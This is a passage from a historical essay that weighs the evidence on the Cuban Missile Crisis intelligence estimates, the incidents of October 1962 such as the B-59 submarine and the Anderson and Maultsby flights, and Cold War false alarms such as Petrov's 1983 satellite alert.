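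Zegart looks for the cause in how the agencies worked. Each estimate passed through eight or more stages of drafting and review. An estimate could repeat the previous one's view without justification, but changing that view required every agency to agree that its earlier judgement no longer held. Congressional elections were weeks away, and Kennedy and his advisers had assured the public that the build-up was defensive.

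She also argues that offices lost good reports because of how they divided the work. On 9 September a source quoted Castro's personal pilot as saying that Cuba had "many mobile ramps for intermediate range rockets". The CIA analyst who saw this report was looking for targets for aerial photography, found it too general for that purpose and gave it routine priority. Analysts also had to send any report that photographs could verify to a separate photographic centre. PFIAB found that analysts had misread this rule as a ban on publishing reports of offensive weapons without photographic proof. As a result, the president's daily intelligence summary contained nothing about a possible offensive build-up before 14 October.

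Misreading was only part of the explanation. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review, also refers to a later ban on publication. The White House had been restricting such information since 31 August, when Kennedy said he wanted the news of the SAM sites "put back in the box and nailed tight".

Zegart's account explains the four weeks after the estimate better than it explains the estimate itself. If Kent is right that the important reports arrived after 19 September, their loss cannot explain what the analysts concluded that day. Pressure for consistency might explain it, but Zegart infers that pressure from organisation theory and the political setting, without testimony from the drafters. The August and September papers would also have been much the same if the analysts sincerely held the same view in both months.

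### McCone's dissent

McCone was a Republican businessman with no professional background in intelligence. On 10 August he told senior officials that the unidentified equipment arriving in Cuba might include medium-range ballistic missiles. According to a CIA review published by The Black Vault, he said Moscow might cite the American missiles in Italy and Turkey as justification. On 23 August he told Kennedy that he saw no need for so many surface-to-air missiles unless they were there to help conceal longer-range missiles.

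McCone then left for his honeymoon in Europe and continued the argument by cable. On 10 September he suggested that the Soviets were building the expensive SAM defences to keep American aircraft away while they installed missiles. The Board of National Estimates, Kent's senior panel, replied that there were more reasonable explanations for the SAMs, and that Moscow would probably not think the advantage worth the danger of American intervention. On 16 September McCone drew a comparison with American missiles he had seen in Britain and Italy. He thought crews might pack the equipment so that a missile would be ready a few hours after they had cleared a site and poured a little concrete. After reading the estimate's conclusions, he asked the analysts to reconsider the paragraph on missiles, because a base in Cuba would give Moscow a "most important and effective trading position". But the agencies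 had already endorsed and released the estimate, and they did not change it.

The board did tell McCone, on 11 September, what might change its mind. Because so much information was leaking out of Cuba, it said, a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal travel would be a strong indicator of a secret build-up. Jervis later recommended setting this kind of test in advance. On 12 September McCone's deputy, General Marshall Carter, cabled that Castro had imposed strict censorship and that Western news agencies had lost touch with their correspondents. This was close to the sign the board had named, though it concerned journalists rather than refugees.

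McCone was right about the missiles, but it is less clear that he reasoned better than the analysts. Zegart describes him as a man who always seemed to find signs of Soviet aggression and was often wrong. James Blight and David Welch, whom Smith quotes, see no general lesson in his dissent. Events also cast doubt on his main inference. He had expected the SAM crews to protect the secret, but they did not fire at the U-2 that photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

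McCone did see, though, that Moscow might have something to gain from the missiles even if it never fired them. He also sensibly treated his suspicion as a reason to ask for more photographs. He never put it into the estimates, and Zegart thinks their format discouraged him. Dissenting footnotes usually dealt with disputes about evidence, and McCone had a hypothesis without evidence. The political scientist James Wirtz credits him for leaving the analysts alone, since pressure from their director would have looked like political interference.

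### The gap in the photographs

On 10 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, sent the CIA pointed questions through McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. He asked how important flights over Cuban soil were, how much the agency would lose if it photographed the island at an angle from outside its borders, and whether anyone planning the flights wanted to provoke an incident. The CIA had proposed two long flights over the parts of the island it had not yet covered. At a meeting that evening Rusk accepted that the agency needed the information, but he wanted the aircraft over land for as short a time as possible and well away from the SAM sites. The two long flights became four limited ones, of which two would stay off the coast and two would cross only small parts of Cuba.

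The CIA also added to the delay by deciding to fly only when clouds covered less than a quarter of the route, so the first of the four missions took off only on 26 September and the last on 7 October. They found more SAMs and coastal missiles but did not cover the interior. When McCone complained on 4 October that the agency had no recent photographs of central or western Cuba, the officials present argued heatedly about whether anyone had imposed limits on the flights. Reports of missiles in western Cuba were accumulating by then, and on 9 October the officials agreed to send one flight across it, which took place on 14 October.

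The CIA's later timetable of the build-up gives some idea of what U-2 flights could have found during the gap. Soviet crews began work at San Cristóbal, where the U-2 eventually found the missiles, between 15 and 20 September, so a flight there in the second week of September would have found nothing. But crews had begun an intermediate-range site at Guanajay by 5 September. A flight there might have photographed early construction before the analysts finished their estimate, though photo interpreters might not have recognised it so early.

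### Soviet forces that the Americans missed

Kent distinguished facts that somebody knows from decisions that nobody has made yet. Khrushchev's next move may have been an unmade decision, but the number of Soviet soldiers in Cuba was a known fact in Moscow, and the analysts badly underestimated it at 4,000. According to Zegart, Soviet records later put the number at 41,900, and the Americans did not learn the full number for 25 years. The larger figure may describe the deployment at its height, in which case the error on 19 September was somewhat less than tenfold.

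The CIA's cables suggest how it came to undercount the Soviet personnel in Cuba. On 17 September Carter counted nine unannounced voyages by Soviet passenger ships, with two more on the way, and estimated from these a total of about 4,200 military technicians. The analysts knew that others had probably come on cargo ships, but did not know that large numbers of soldiers were hidden below deck. The low count also fitted their theory that the Soviets were building air defences. They expected about 24 SAM sites and thought each needed at least 125 trained people, or at least 3,000 in all, so a total of about 4,000 seemed right.

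In June 1963, after the Soviet missile units had left Cuba, the CIA (1963) estimated that 12,000 to 13,000 Soviet troops remained, and could not rule out several thousand more. This estimate was about three times the one it had made in the middle of the build-up.

Nuclear warheads were even harder to find. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), written during the crisis, reported no positive evidence of warheads on the island and identified no storage sites of the usual, highly secure Soviet type. The analysts did not suspect that the 104 tactical warheads were there. The September analysts had expected more short-range missiles, but their conclusions addressed whether these weapons were "offensive" and did not mention nuclear warheads. An American commander who planned an invasion from the September estimate would have expected a few thousand technicians but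 met more than 40,000 troops, some with nuclear weapons.

### What Khrushchev expected

Khrushchev had reasons to fear for Cuba. At a meeting on 21 August 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called for every possible aggressive step in sabotage and guerrilla warfare. Robert Kennedy asked whether the United States could provoke an attack on its naval base at Guantánamo so that it could retaliate. McCone wrote a plan the same day that ended with American forces occupying the country, but the officials did not adopt it. Khrushchev had already made his decision in May, so these papers show what some Americans wanted, not what he knew. In September an American source reported that Mexico and Brazil, like Khrushchev, expected an invasion and were discussing whether to break with Castro beforehand. The National Security Archive (2024) blames the crisis on "adventurism" by both sides, citing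 Kennedy's harassment of Cuba and Khrushchev's secret deployment.

The missiles were supposed to remove this danger. Smith explains that Khrushchev expected the United States to hold back once it discovered missiles that were ready to fire. He took the Jupiter missiles in Turkey as his precedent. But if the Americans found the missiles in Cuba while crews were still setting them up, they would have both a reason and an opportunity to attack.

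Historians disagree about what Khrushchev thought of Kennedy. Serhii Plokhy, whose book is the subject of Library Journal's *Nuclear Folly*, says Khrushchev underestimated Kennedy's resolve after the Bay of Pigs and believed he could bully him. Kent guessed something similar in 1964. The poet Robert Frost, back from Moscow in September 1962, told reporters that Khrushchev thought Americans too liberal to fight. But Stewart Udall, who had travelled with Frost, later doubted it, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*. Smith, relying on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, holds that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, not weak. Khrushchev may have believed both, since a leader can expect a stronger country to attack a poorly defended island and still doubt that it would risk nuclear war once missiles were in place.

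He also had some grounds for expecting secrecy to hold. The deployment was code-named Anadyr, after a region in the Soviet Far East, and some crews received Arctic clothing to suggest a northern destination. Officers passed sensitive orders in writing or by word of mouth rather than by radio, so that the Americans could not intercept them. According to Caddell, Moscow lied to Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, who repeated the lies convincingly. The secrecy kept Dobrynin from judging the plan, although he was well placed to predict the American reaction. Kent had wondered instead whether Dobrynin warned his government about the American mood and was ignored.

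The Russian defence ministry's files, which the Wilson Center has put online, show that the operation in Cuba was much less careful. Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok drew on them for a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, commander of the Soviet missile forces, went to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert to put the proposal to Castro. He reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the island and saw few roads, little forest and not enough palms. His objection apparently never reached Khrushchev. Radchenko and Zubok call the plan "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble whose success depended on improbably good luck".

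Khrushchev's luck lasted for several months. American intelligence missed the missiles at sea and in port, and bad weather and Rusk's caution then delayed the discovery of the launch sites for a few more weeks. The sites were easy to recognise once a U-2 flew over San Cristóbal. It was therefore reasonable for Khrushchev to expect secrecy during the voyage, but he had little basis for expecting it once the missiles were in Cuba, and his own officers could have told him so.

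### What better estimates might have changed

The estimates and cables are good evidence of what the agencies believed and why, but weaker evidence of what the leaders would have done with better advice. McCone had raised the possibility of missiles in Cuba with Kennedy in August, before the September paper. On 23 August Kennedy asked how the United States could destroy such missiles and whether it should warn Moscow in advance. He gave the public warning on 4 September. Six days later his officials cut back the flights that might have found the missiles. Kent doubted that the government would have acted urgently on any revision of the paper that the evidence could justify in early October.

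Earlier discovery might have let Kennedy press Khrushchev privately before any missile was ready to fire. It might also have made an air strike more tempting, because the missiles could not yet be fired. Zegart concludes from the ExComm transcripts that Kennedy would have ordered a strike if he had decided on the first day of the crisis instead of the seventh. Khrushchev had already disregarded Gromyko's accurate warning about how the Americans would react.

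## Records and testimony on the most dangerous days of October 1962

Kennedy secretly taped many of ExComm's meetings, and archivists released what was supposedly the last batch of transcripts in 2004. No such recordings exist for the Presidium, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union. For events at sea and in Cuba, historians have some Soviet telegrams, American logs and maps, and the memories of men who mostly kept quiet for decades. The quality of the evidence therefore varies greatly between incidents, and it is weak for the most famous one, aboard the submarine B-59.

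### From air strike to blockade

On the tape of ExComm's first meeting, on 16 October, Kennedy said that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. He left open only how much else to attack. Late on 18 October he recorded a note saying that opinion had switched during the day from an air strike to a blockade.

According to Morgan, Kennedy came to prefer a blockade because it would kill fewer people and give Khrushchev time to think. It would also leave an air strike available if Khrushchev refused. But nobody on ExComm could show that stopping ships would by itself remove the missiles that had already arrived.

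The sociologist David Gibson, whose study of the recordings Morgan summarises, thinks the group reached agreement partly because it stopped discussing some of the risks. One was that, if the blockade failed, Kennedy might have to bomb missiles that were by then ready to fire. Gibson also thinks the advisers adjusted their arguments to the president's leanings. If he is right, the group did not decide on the merits alone. But the extra days still mattered, because acting on the government's first preference would have killed Soviet troops before it had tried anything milder.

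The tapes cannot show how far Gibson is right. ExComm did much of its arguing at the State Department, where nobody was recording, and there is no tape of the 20 October meeting at which Kennedy decided on the blockade. Transcripts also cannot show whether people who stopped mentioning a risk had stopped worrying about it.

On the tapes of 27 October, Kennedy disagrees with most of his advisers. They wanted to accept the offer in Khrushchev's first letter and ignore the demand about Turkey in the second. Kennedy kept returning to the Jupiter missiles in Turkey because he thought the crisis would end sooner if Khrushchev could present their removal as a win. He eventually agreed to leave Turkey out of the formal reply, adjourned the meeting at 7.45 p.m. and told a smaller group that he would secretly offer to remove the missiles.

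### The alert and the missile test

Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that its commander, General Thomas Power, then addressed his officers over an uncoded radio circuit, where Soviet listeners could have heard him. Kennedy's government had decided on the alert, but Power chose the uncoded circuit himself. Kramer (1995) writes in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that the Warsaw Pact had already declared a joint alert on 23 October, although Moscow had not told its allies about the missiles before Washington revealed them.

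Khrushchev offered terms two days after the American alert. Washington had hoped the alert would push him to seek a settlement, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

Sagan also describes a missile test that nobody thought to cancel. During the alert, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put nuclear warheads on missiles they normally used for tests. On 26 October they launched another missile there, an unarmed Atlas, because the test schedule called for it. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads but not the schedule might have taken the launch for the start of an attack. The launch is well documented, but the danger it posed is hypothetical, since the missile flew towards the Marshall Islands rather than the Soviet Union and no known Soviet record mentions any alarm. American radar operators did make a mistake of this kind on 28 October, when they reported a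 launch from Cuba that never happened.

### The shooting down of Rudolf Anderson

Soviet troops in Cuba spent the night of 26 October expecting an American attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Major Nikolai Serovoi, who was on duty at an air-defence headquarters and remembered a quiet dawn, an empty radar screen and badly strained nerves. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island, had told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck his sites. Khrushchev and his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, approved this only as a response to an attack. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire at U-2s because he feared the Americans would strike back.

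Major Rudolf Anderson flew his U-2 over eastern Cuba the next morning. The crew of a missile battery tracked him and called headquarters. Pliyev was out, and his deputy, General Grechko, authorised them to fire. The missiles killed Anderson. In *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, Malinovsky (1962) gave the time as 18.20 in Moscow, which was 11.20 a.m. in Washington, and explained that the troops had fired to keep the aircraft's photographs out of American hands.

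He also listed the aircraft's route, which passed over the American base at Guantánamo. This fits the journalist Michael Dobbs's finding that Soviet generals feared Anderson had photographed nuclear cruise missiles they had moved to within 15 miles of the base. The National Security Archive (2008) presented Dobbs's book, *One Minute to Midnight*, alongside some of his sources. The evidence for the shootdown and its immediate motive is strong, since the minister responsible reported both within a day.

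Nobody in ExComm could explain why Khrushchev would shoot down an American aircraft when he had just offered a settlement. They were puzzled only because they made the mistake Jervis describes and assumed that one person had decided both things.

Kennedy had earlier said he would attack any missile site that shot down a U-2. The State Department's list of records for the day, *October 27, 1962*, includes notes of the Joint Chiefs discussing retaliation. Kennedy decided against a strike because it would kill Russians just as a deal had become possible.

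His restraint might not have survived a second loss. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the military wanted to arm reconnaissance aircraft and return fire. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962), he added that the government would have to do so. The next afternoon Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty" and ordered him to start dismantling the missiles (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962). By half past six Malinovsky had also forbidden him to use his anti-aircraft missiles or to send up fighters that might collide with American aircraft. Both governments took steps to prevent another incident, but Moscow gave its orders only after Khrushchev had accepted the deal.

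### Charles Maultsby over Siberia

A second U-2 was in trouble at almost the same time. Captain Charles Maultsby had left Alaska for the North Pole at midnight local time to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Such flights had continued routinely through October. The northern lights dazzled him, and he could not fix his position by the stars. At about noon Washington time, he crossed into Soviet airspace.

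The National Security Archive (2008) gives a timetable of the flight based on maps and memoranda that Dobbs found. At 11.56 a.m. Washington time, Soviet fighters took off to intercept Maultsby. Others took off from a second base at 12.29 p.m., but none could bring him down. The Americans were following the chase through intercepted Soviet air-defence messages, but they could not tell him what they knew because the eavesdropping was secret. Navigators told him by radio to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. Two American F-102 fighters carrying nuclear warheads went up to escort him home and meet the Soviet aircraft. He ran out of fuel, glided for nearly an hour and landed at 2.25 p.m.

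McNamara heard about the flight at 1.41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after the intrusion began, and told Kennedy four minutes later. By then Maultsby was already gliding towards Alaska, so they could do little except cancel the next flights. Pilots, navigators and regional commanders had dealt with the emergency, including the decision to send up nuclear-armed fighters.

On 28 October Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken Maultsby's U-2 for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". His letter is good evidence that a Soviet commander could have made this mistake, but weaker evidence that anyone in Moscow did, because he wrote it after the event and had a grievance to press. The map shows that Soviet pilots chased Maultsby, but not whether their superiors took his plane for a bomber.

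### The submarine B-59

On 1 October, four Soviet diesel submarines had secretly left the Kola Peninsula, in the Arctic, for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 21 ordinary torpedoes and one with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy was hunting the submarines but did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

On 24 October McNamara told ExComm that destroyers would signal submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) quotes Robert Kennedy's note that this was "the time of greatest worry to the President". McNamara had tried to get details from Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations. According to McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, the admiral told them with strong expletives that it was none of their business.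 After that McNamara received briefings every half hour, but it remains unclear whether the ships followed the procedures he had been told about.

The State Department tried to explain the charges in a notice of 24 October to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. It described "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" (National Security Archive, 2012), and submarines that heard them were to surface on an easterly course. The submarine commanders later said that they had never received the notice. Like General Short's superiors in 1941, officials in Washington assumed that the recipients understood a message as they did. Sailors on at least one destroyer also packed charges in cardboard so that they would explode deeper, beside the submarine rather than far above it.

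American records firmly establish what happened outside the Soviet submarine B-59. The logs of the destroyers *Beale* and *Cony* record practice depth charges and the submarine's surfacing on the evening of 27 October. But the story that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, nearly used his nuclear torpedo comes entirely from later recollections, which conflict with one another.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team aboard, places the crisis under water in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. In his account, the batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was at least 45 degrees Celsius, and officers were fainting one after another. After about four hours of this, an explosion stronger than the others shook the boat. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then controlled himself,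 consulted the deputy political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines and was not aboard B-59, gave a different version in 2012. According to the National Security Archive, he said that B-59 had already surfaced when American searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. In his account, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes the formal vote among three officers that appears in many popular retellings.

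Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, at a Moscow conference. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), he said that an aircraft had blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired its guns. He said the captain, Savitsky, might instinctively have ordered a dive, and that under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. But he said that Savitsky "physically could not give any orders", and that it soon became clear the shots were passing alongside. He did not mention an order to use the nuclear torpedo or any role of his own in preventing one.

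The National Security Archive treats Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation of the near-launch. The talk confirms the setting, but on the central point Arkhipov came closer to denying the story. He had a motive to deny it, because he considered the newspaper article that first told it a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces. In 2002 Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov's later account differed strikingly from the view they had attributed to the commanders as a group. Two other B-59 officers also supported the story, though neither had witnessed the exchange on the conning tower.

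Savitsky probably talked about using the torpedo, since several men who served with him said so and the Soviet navy gained nothing from the story. It remains uncertain whether he gave a serious order and, if he did, whether it came before or after surfacing. Morgan concludes that B-59 was further from firing than historians once thought.

Accounts also differ on what Savitsky was allowed to do. Arkhipov quoted written instructions that permitted the use of conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander or in response to an armed attack. The National Security Archive reports separate oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. On another submarine, B-130, the captain made a show of preparing his nuclear torpedo to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the weapon warned him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters.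 The captain later told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, because "we would go up with it if we did".

Orlov feared an accident more than a deliberate launch. Exhausted men were working with failing equipment at dangerous temperatures, and an accidental launch would have looked to the Americans like an attack. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, stresses how unreliable the submarines' communications were. Arkhipov said the crews followed the crisis through bits of American public radio and only learned how close war had been when they got home. A fifth submarine, B-75, carried two nuclear torpedoes and had orders to use any weapon to defend Soviet transport ships if the ships were attacked. Moscow recalled it after Kennedy announced the quarantine.

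### Authority over tactical nuclear weapons

At the Havana conference of 1992, General Anatoli Gribkov, one of the planners of the Soviet deployment, horrified McNamara by saying that Pliyev had been free to use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. Soviet documents that became available later complicate this claim. In September 1962 officers drafted an order giving Pliyev this authority if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky did not sign it. On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliyev to repel an attack with all his forces except the nuclear ones, and on 27 October he repeated that Pliyev must not use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval. Khrushchev may have given Pliyev some freedom orally in the summer, but the main evidence for this is Gribkov's testimony.

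By the most dangerous days of the crisis, Pliyev did not have the authority to use nuclear weapons, though he and his officers were able to. The cruise-missile warheads had no locks, and according to Morgan, a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched one. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, moved some of them closer to remote units to save time if the order came. Three cruise missiles with 14-kiloton warheads were ready for use against Guantánamo and its garrison of about 5,000 Marines.

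Morgan argues that local commanders would probably have fired some of these weapons during an invasion, and cites the shooting down of Anderson as a precedent. That incident shows that frightened officers sometimes ignored orders. But firing an anti-aircraft missile is a much smaller step than starting a nuclear war, and the officers who shot at Anderson may have felt that the permission to resist an air attack partly covered them. Beloborodov wrote that tactical nuclear weapons were the only way to stop an attacker with a ten-to-one advantage, but the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes him as saying that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war".

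On 26 October McCone showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna, a short-range Soviet rocket, and pointed out that it could carry a nuclear warhead, but nobody pursued the matter. Morgan blames this on wishful thinking among the officers who wanted to invade. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, agrees that the intelligence errors would have been devastating for the invaders, but thinks they did not affect how the crisis ended.

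The weapons posed this danger only if Kennedy invaded. Morgan believes Kennedy would have invaded if there had been no deal on 28 October, because he had told the military to be ready on 29 or 30 October. But in 1987 Dean Rusk said that Kennedy had prepared an alternative, in which the United Nations would publicly propose trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. No document from 1962 confirms this, so it is uncertain how close Kennedy came to invading.

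### Castro's letter

Castro was also sure that the Americans would invade. During the night of 26–27 October he went to the Soviet embassy and dictated a letter for Khrushchev to the ambassador, Alexander Alekseyev. He urged the Soviet Union, if the United States invaded Cuba, to remove the American danger forever in what he called an act of legitimate self-defence, however "harsh and terrible the solution would be". When Alekseyev asked whether he meant that Moscow should launch its missiles first, Castro replied that he did not want to say so directly.

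Khrushchev took Castro's letter as a proposal for a nuclear first strike, and complained about it in a letter on 30 October. Castro replied the next day that he had not suggested attacking in the middle of the crisis, only after an American invasion had begun. Morgan thinks Khrushchev read Castro's letter correctly. Khrushchev was right that Castro wanted the Soviet Union to be the first to use nuclear weapons, but his complaint left out Castro's condition that the Americans invade first.

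The letter probably had the opposite effect from what Castro wanted. Khrushchev later told Alekseyev that the ambassador's telegram had helped force him to accept Kennedy's terms. Alekseyev's first warning reached Moscow at 2 p.m. on 27 October, but the full letter did not arrive until 1 p.m. on 28 October, and the Presidium had met that morning to discuss the settlement. So Khrushchev may have decided after seeing only the warning. He had also sent both his offers to Kennedy before Anderson's death, and he could use an alarming letter from Castro to excuse a retreat that Castro resented.

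### What the participants remembered

A conference at Harvard in 1987 brought Soviet and American participants together, and Cubans joined later conferences in Moscow and Havana. The meetings produced information that historians might not otherwise have obtained for decades. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an early attempt to combine the two sides' accounts, Garthoff stressed that his new Soviet informants had known the events directly or had access to the records. But their access did not let anyone else check those records. Kennedy, Khrushchev, Savitsky and Arkhipov were all dead by the time of the 2002 Havana conference, which Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) described as part of an exhaustive oral history.

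Participants also read each other's books. In his 1997 talk, Arkhipov relied on Robert Kennedy's memoir for the president's fears about submarines. He placed them on the morning of 27 October, but the ExComm discussion took place on 24 October. An officer can sincerely remember his own part in an event and still fit it into a story he learned from someone else's memoir.

American witnesses were no more reliable. In 1975 the Air Force general David Burchinal described McNamara rushing from a meeting about Maultsby and shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not yet exist. Several officials said Soviet and American ships had come "eyeball to eyeball" at the quarantine line, but Dobbs found that this never happened. When the National Security Archive obtained files on Operation Mongoose during the early conferences, the American delegates had to take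 the Soviet and Cuban fear of invasion more seriously.

Sometimes a document confirms what people remembered. Russian sources had said that Malinovsky rebuked Pliyev only mildly for shooting down Anderson's plane, and they had quoted the words "too hasty" before his telegram to Pliyev became public. The telegram contains the same phrase.

Papers from 1962 need the same care as memories, because officials also wrote them to protect themselves. As the National Security Archive points out, an official Air Force history rates Maultsby's stray flight a complete success. In a draft report from December 1962, the Soviet submarine commanders accused the Americans of firing a torpedo at the submarine B-36, although the US Navy had orders not to attack. The same draft does not mention any incident on B-59. The National Security Archive takes this omission as a sign that the commanders were hiding one,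 but they would also have had nothing to mention if no incident had occurred. The Russian files on the submarine operation might settle the question, but they were still secret in 2022.

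## Warning systems in operation, from radar to RYaN

On the morning of 28 October 1962, as the Cuban crisis was ending, American radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Sagan explains in *The Limits of Safety* that they had been running a training tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for a real attack, and realised their error when no explosion occurred.

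Anyone who builds a warning system has to decide in advance what an attack will look like. Cold War radars and satellites were designed to detect missiles in flight. RYaN, a Soviet-bloc intelligence programme of the 1980s, was meant to detect an attack earlier, while Western governments were still preparing to launch.

### American alarms

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how American missile crews under the Great Plains received warning of a massive Soviet strike early on 9 November 1979. The crews strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* connects this alarm with a telephone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. He heard that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, was reporting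 Soviet missiles. He was about to call Carter when he learned that the report was false. According to the Arms Control Association, software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD twice produced false reports of missiles.

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* compares four false alarms in the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia. Each probably lasted less than ten minutes, and military officers handled most of them. In three cases, they decided not to respond because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Those satellites detect the flames of rising missiles, which a simulation on a headquarters computer does not produce, so they gave the officers independent evidence. In the remaining case, in September 1983, the false alarm came from the satellites.

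### Stanislav Petrov and the satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) estimates that Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles fired from American soil. By 1983, satellites covering all the American missile fields had raised this to about 30 minutes, though Miles puts it at 25 at most. But Soviet planners thought the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany that November had a range of 2,500 kilometres, instead of the official 1,800, and calculated that Moscow would have only about eight minutes' warning of them.

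Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The computers of Oko, a satellite system about a year old, indicated that the United States had launched intercontinental missiles.

Accounts differ on the size of the attack the system showed. Miles writes of a "mass launch", the Arms Control Association describes a small salvo, and Petrov spoke of five missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet alarms were graded, for example, as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The software may have put five missiles in the top grade, but Podvig warns that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available. Historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

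Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch and then judged the alarm false. He later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Five missiles could not have come close to destroying the Soviet nuclear forces.

Petrov's argument was good but not conclusive. Soviet planners also feared an attack on their leaders and headquarters, which would have needed far fewer missiles. Petrov relied on a theory of how the adversary would behave, as Kent's analysts had in September 1962, but unlike them he was right. He also had more reason than they did to doubt his evidence, since it all came from one new system. Its satellites had registered reflected sunlight as the flames of missiles.

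The best-known version of the story, in which Petrov stood alone between the machine and a nuclear war, may overstate his role. The Arms Control Association reports that Petrov later said he broke the rules by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig writes instead that Petrov told the next command centre the alarm was false. Podvig also thinks the computers may have sent the most serious alarms up the chain automatically, with the officers' assessment to follow. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, but he did advise them not to believe it.

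The General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion straight away, according to Miles, who argues that commanders living in constant fear of a surprise attack would have challenged such a quick dismissal. Their quick acceptance is reasonable evidence that the General Staff was not expecting an attack that night. It is weaker evidence about their fears in general, because an officer could distrust a year-old satellite system and still believe that the Americans might strike during a serious crisis.

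### From alarm to launch order

The officers could also wait without giving up the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. According to Podvig, a high-level commission in the second half of the 1960s chose a strategy of "deep second strike", under which the Soviet Union would absorb an attack and retaliate with the weapons that survived. The planners considered launching on warning, before any warhead had landed, but rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet ones in their silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far from its own territory to give its leaders more time.

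The Soviet response to a real attack would therefore have gone through several stages before a launch. The early-warning command, and perhaps the Air Defence Forces above it, would evaluate the alarm and pass it to the General Staff. The duty officer there would set up a conference call that almost certainly had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connected the system so that they could. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decide against it. A Soviet official told Podvig that the leaders might have treated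 a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

If this account is right, the most dangerous likely result of the September alarm was a preliminary command, and the mistake would have become obvious half an hour later when nothing exploded. The command would have carried some risk, because it would have authorised at least one reserve command post to order retaliation if it detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. But a launch would still have required actual explosions. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, and the system had several safeguards besides him.

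The PFIAB report gives a more alarming picture of Soviet decision-making. According to the report, Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to respond after confirming an incoming attack, and Soviet doctrine favoured pre-emption. In exercises, Soviet forces regularly made their first nuclear strike just before a large NATO nuclear attack. Podvig, however, holds that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces.

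The two accounts partly concern different decisions. Podvig's safeguards dealt with an alarm about missiles already in flight, when waiting for explosions would show whether the alarm was false. A leader who meant to pre-empt could not wait, because he would have to act before any missile flew, relying on intelligence about what the other side had decided. RYaN was supposed to supply that kind of intelligence.

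### RYaN's indicators

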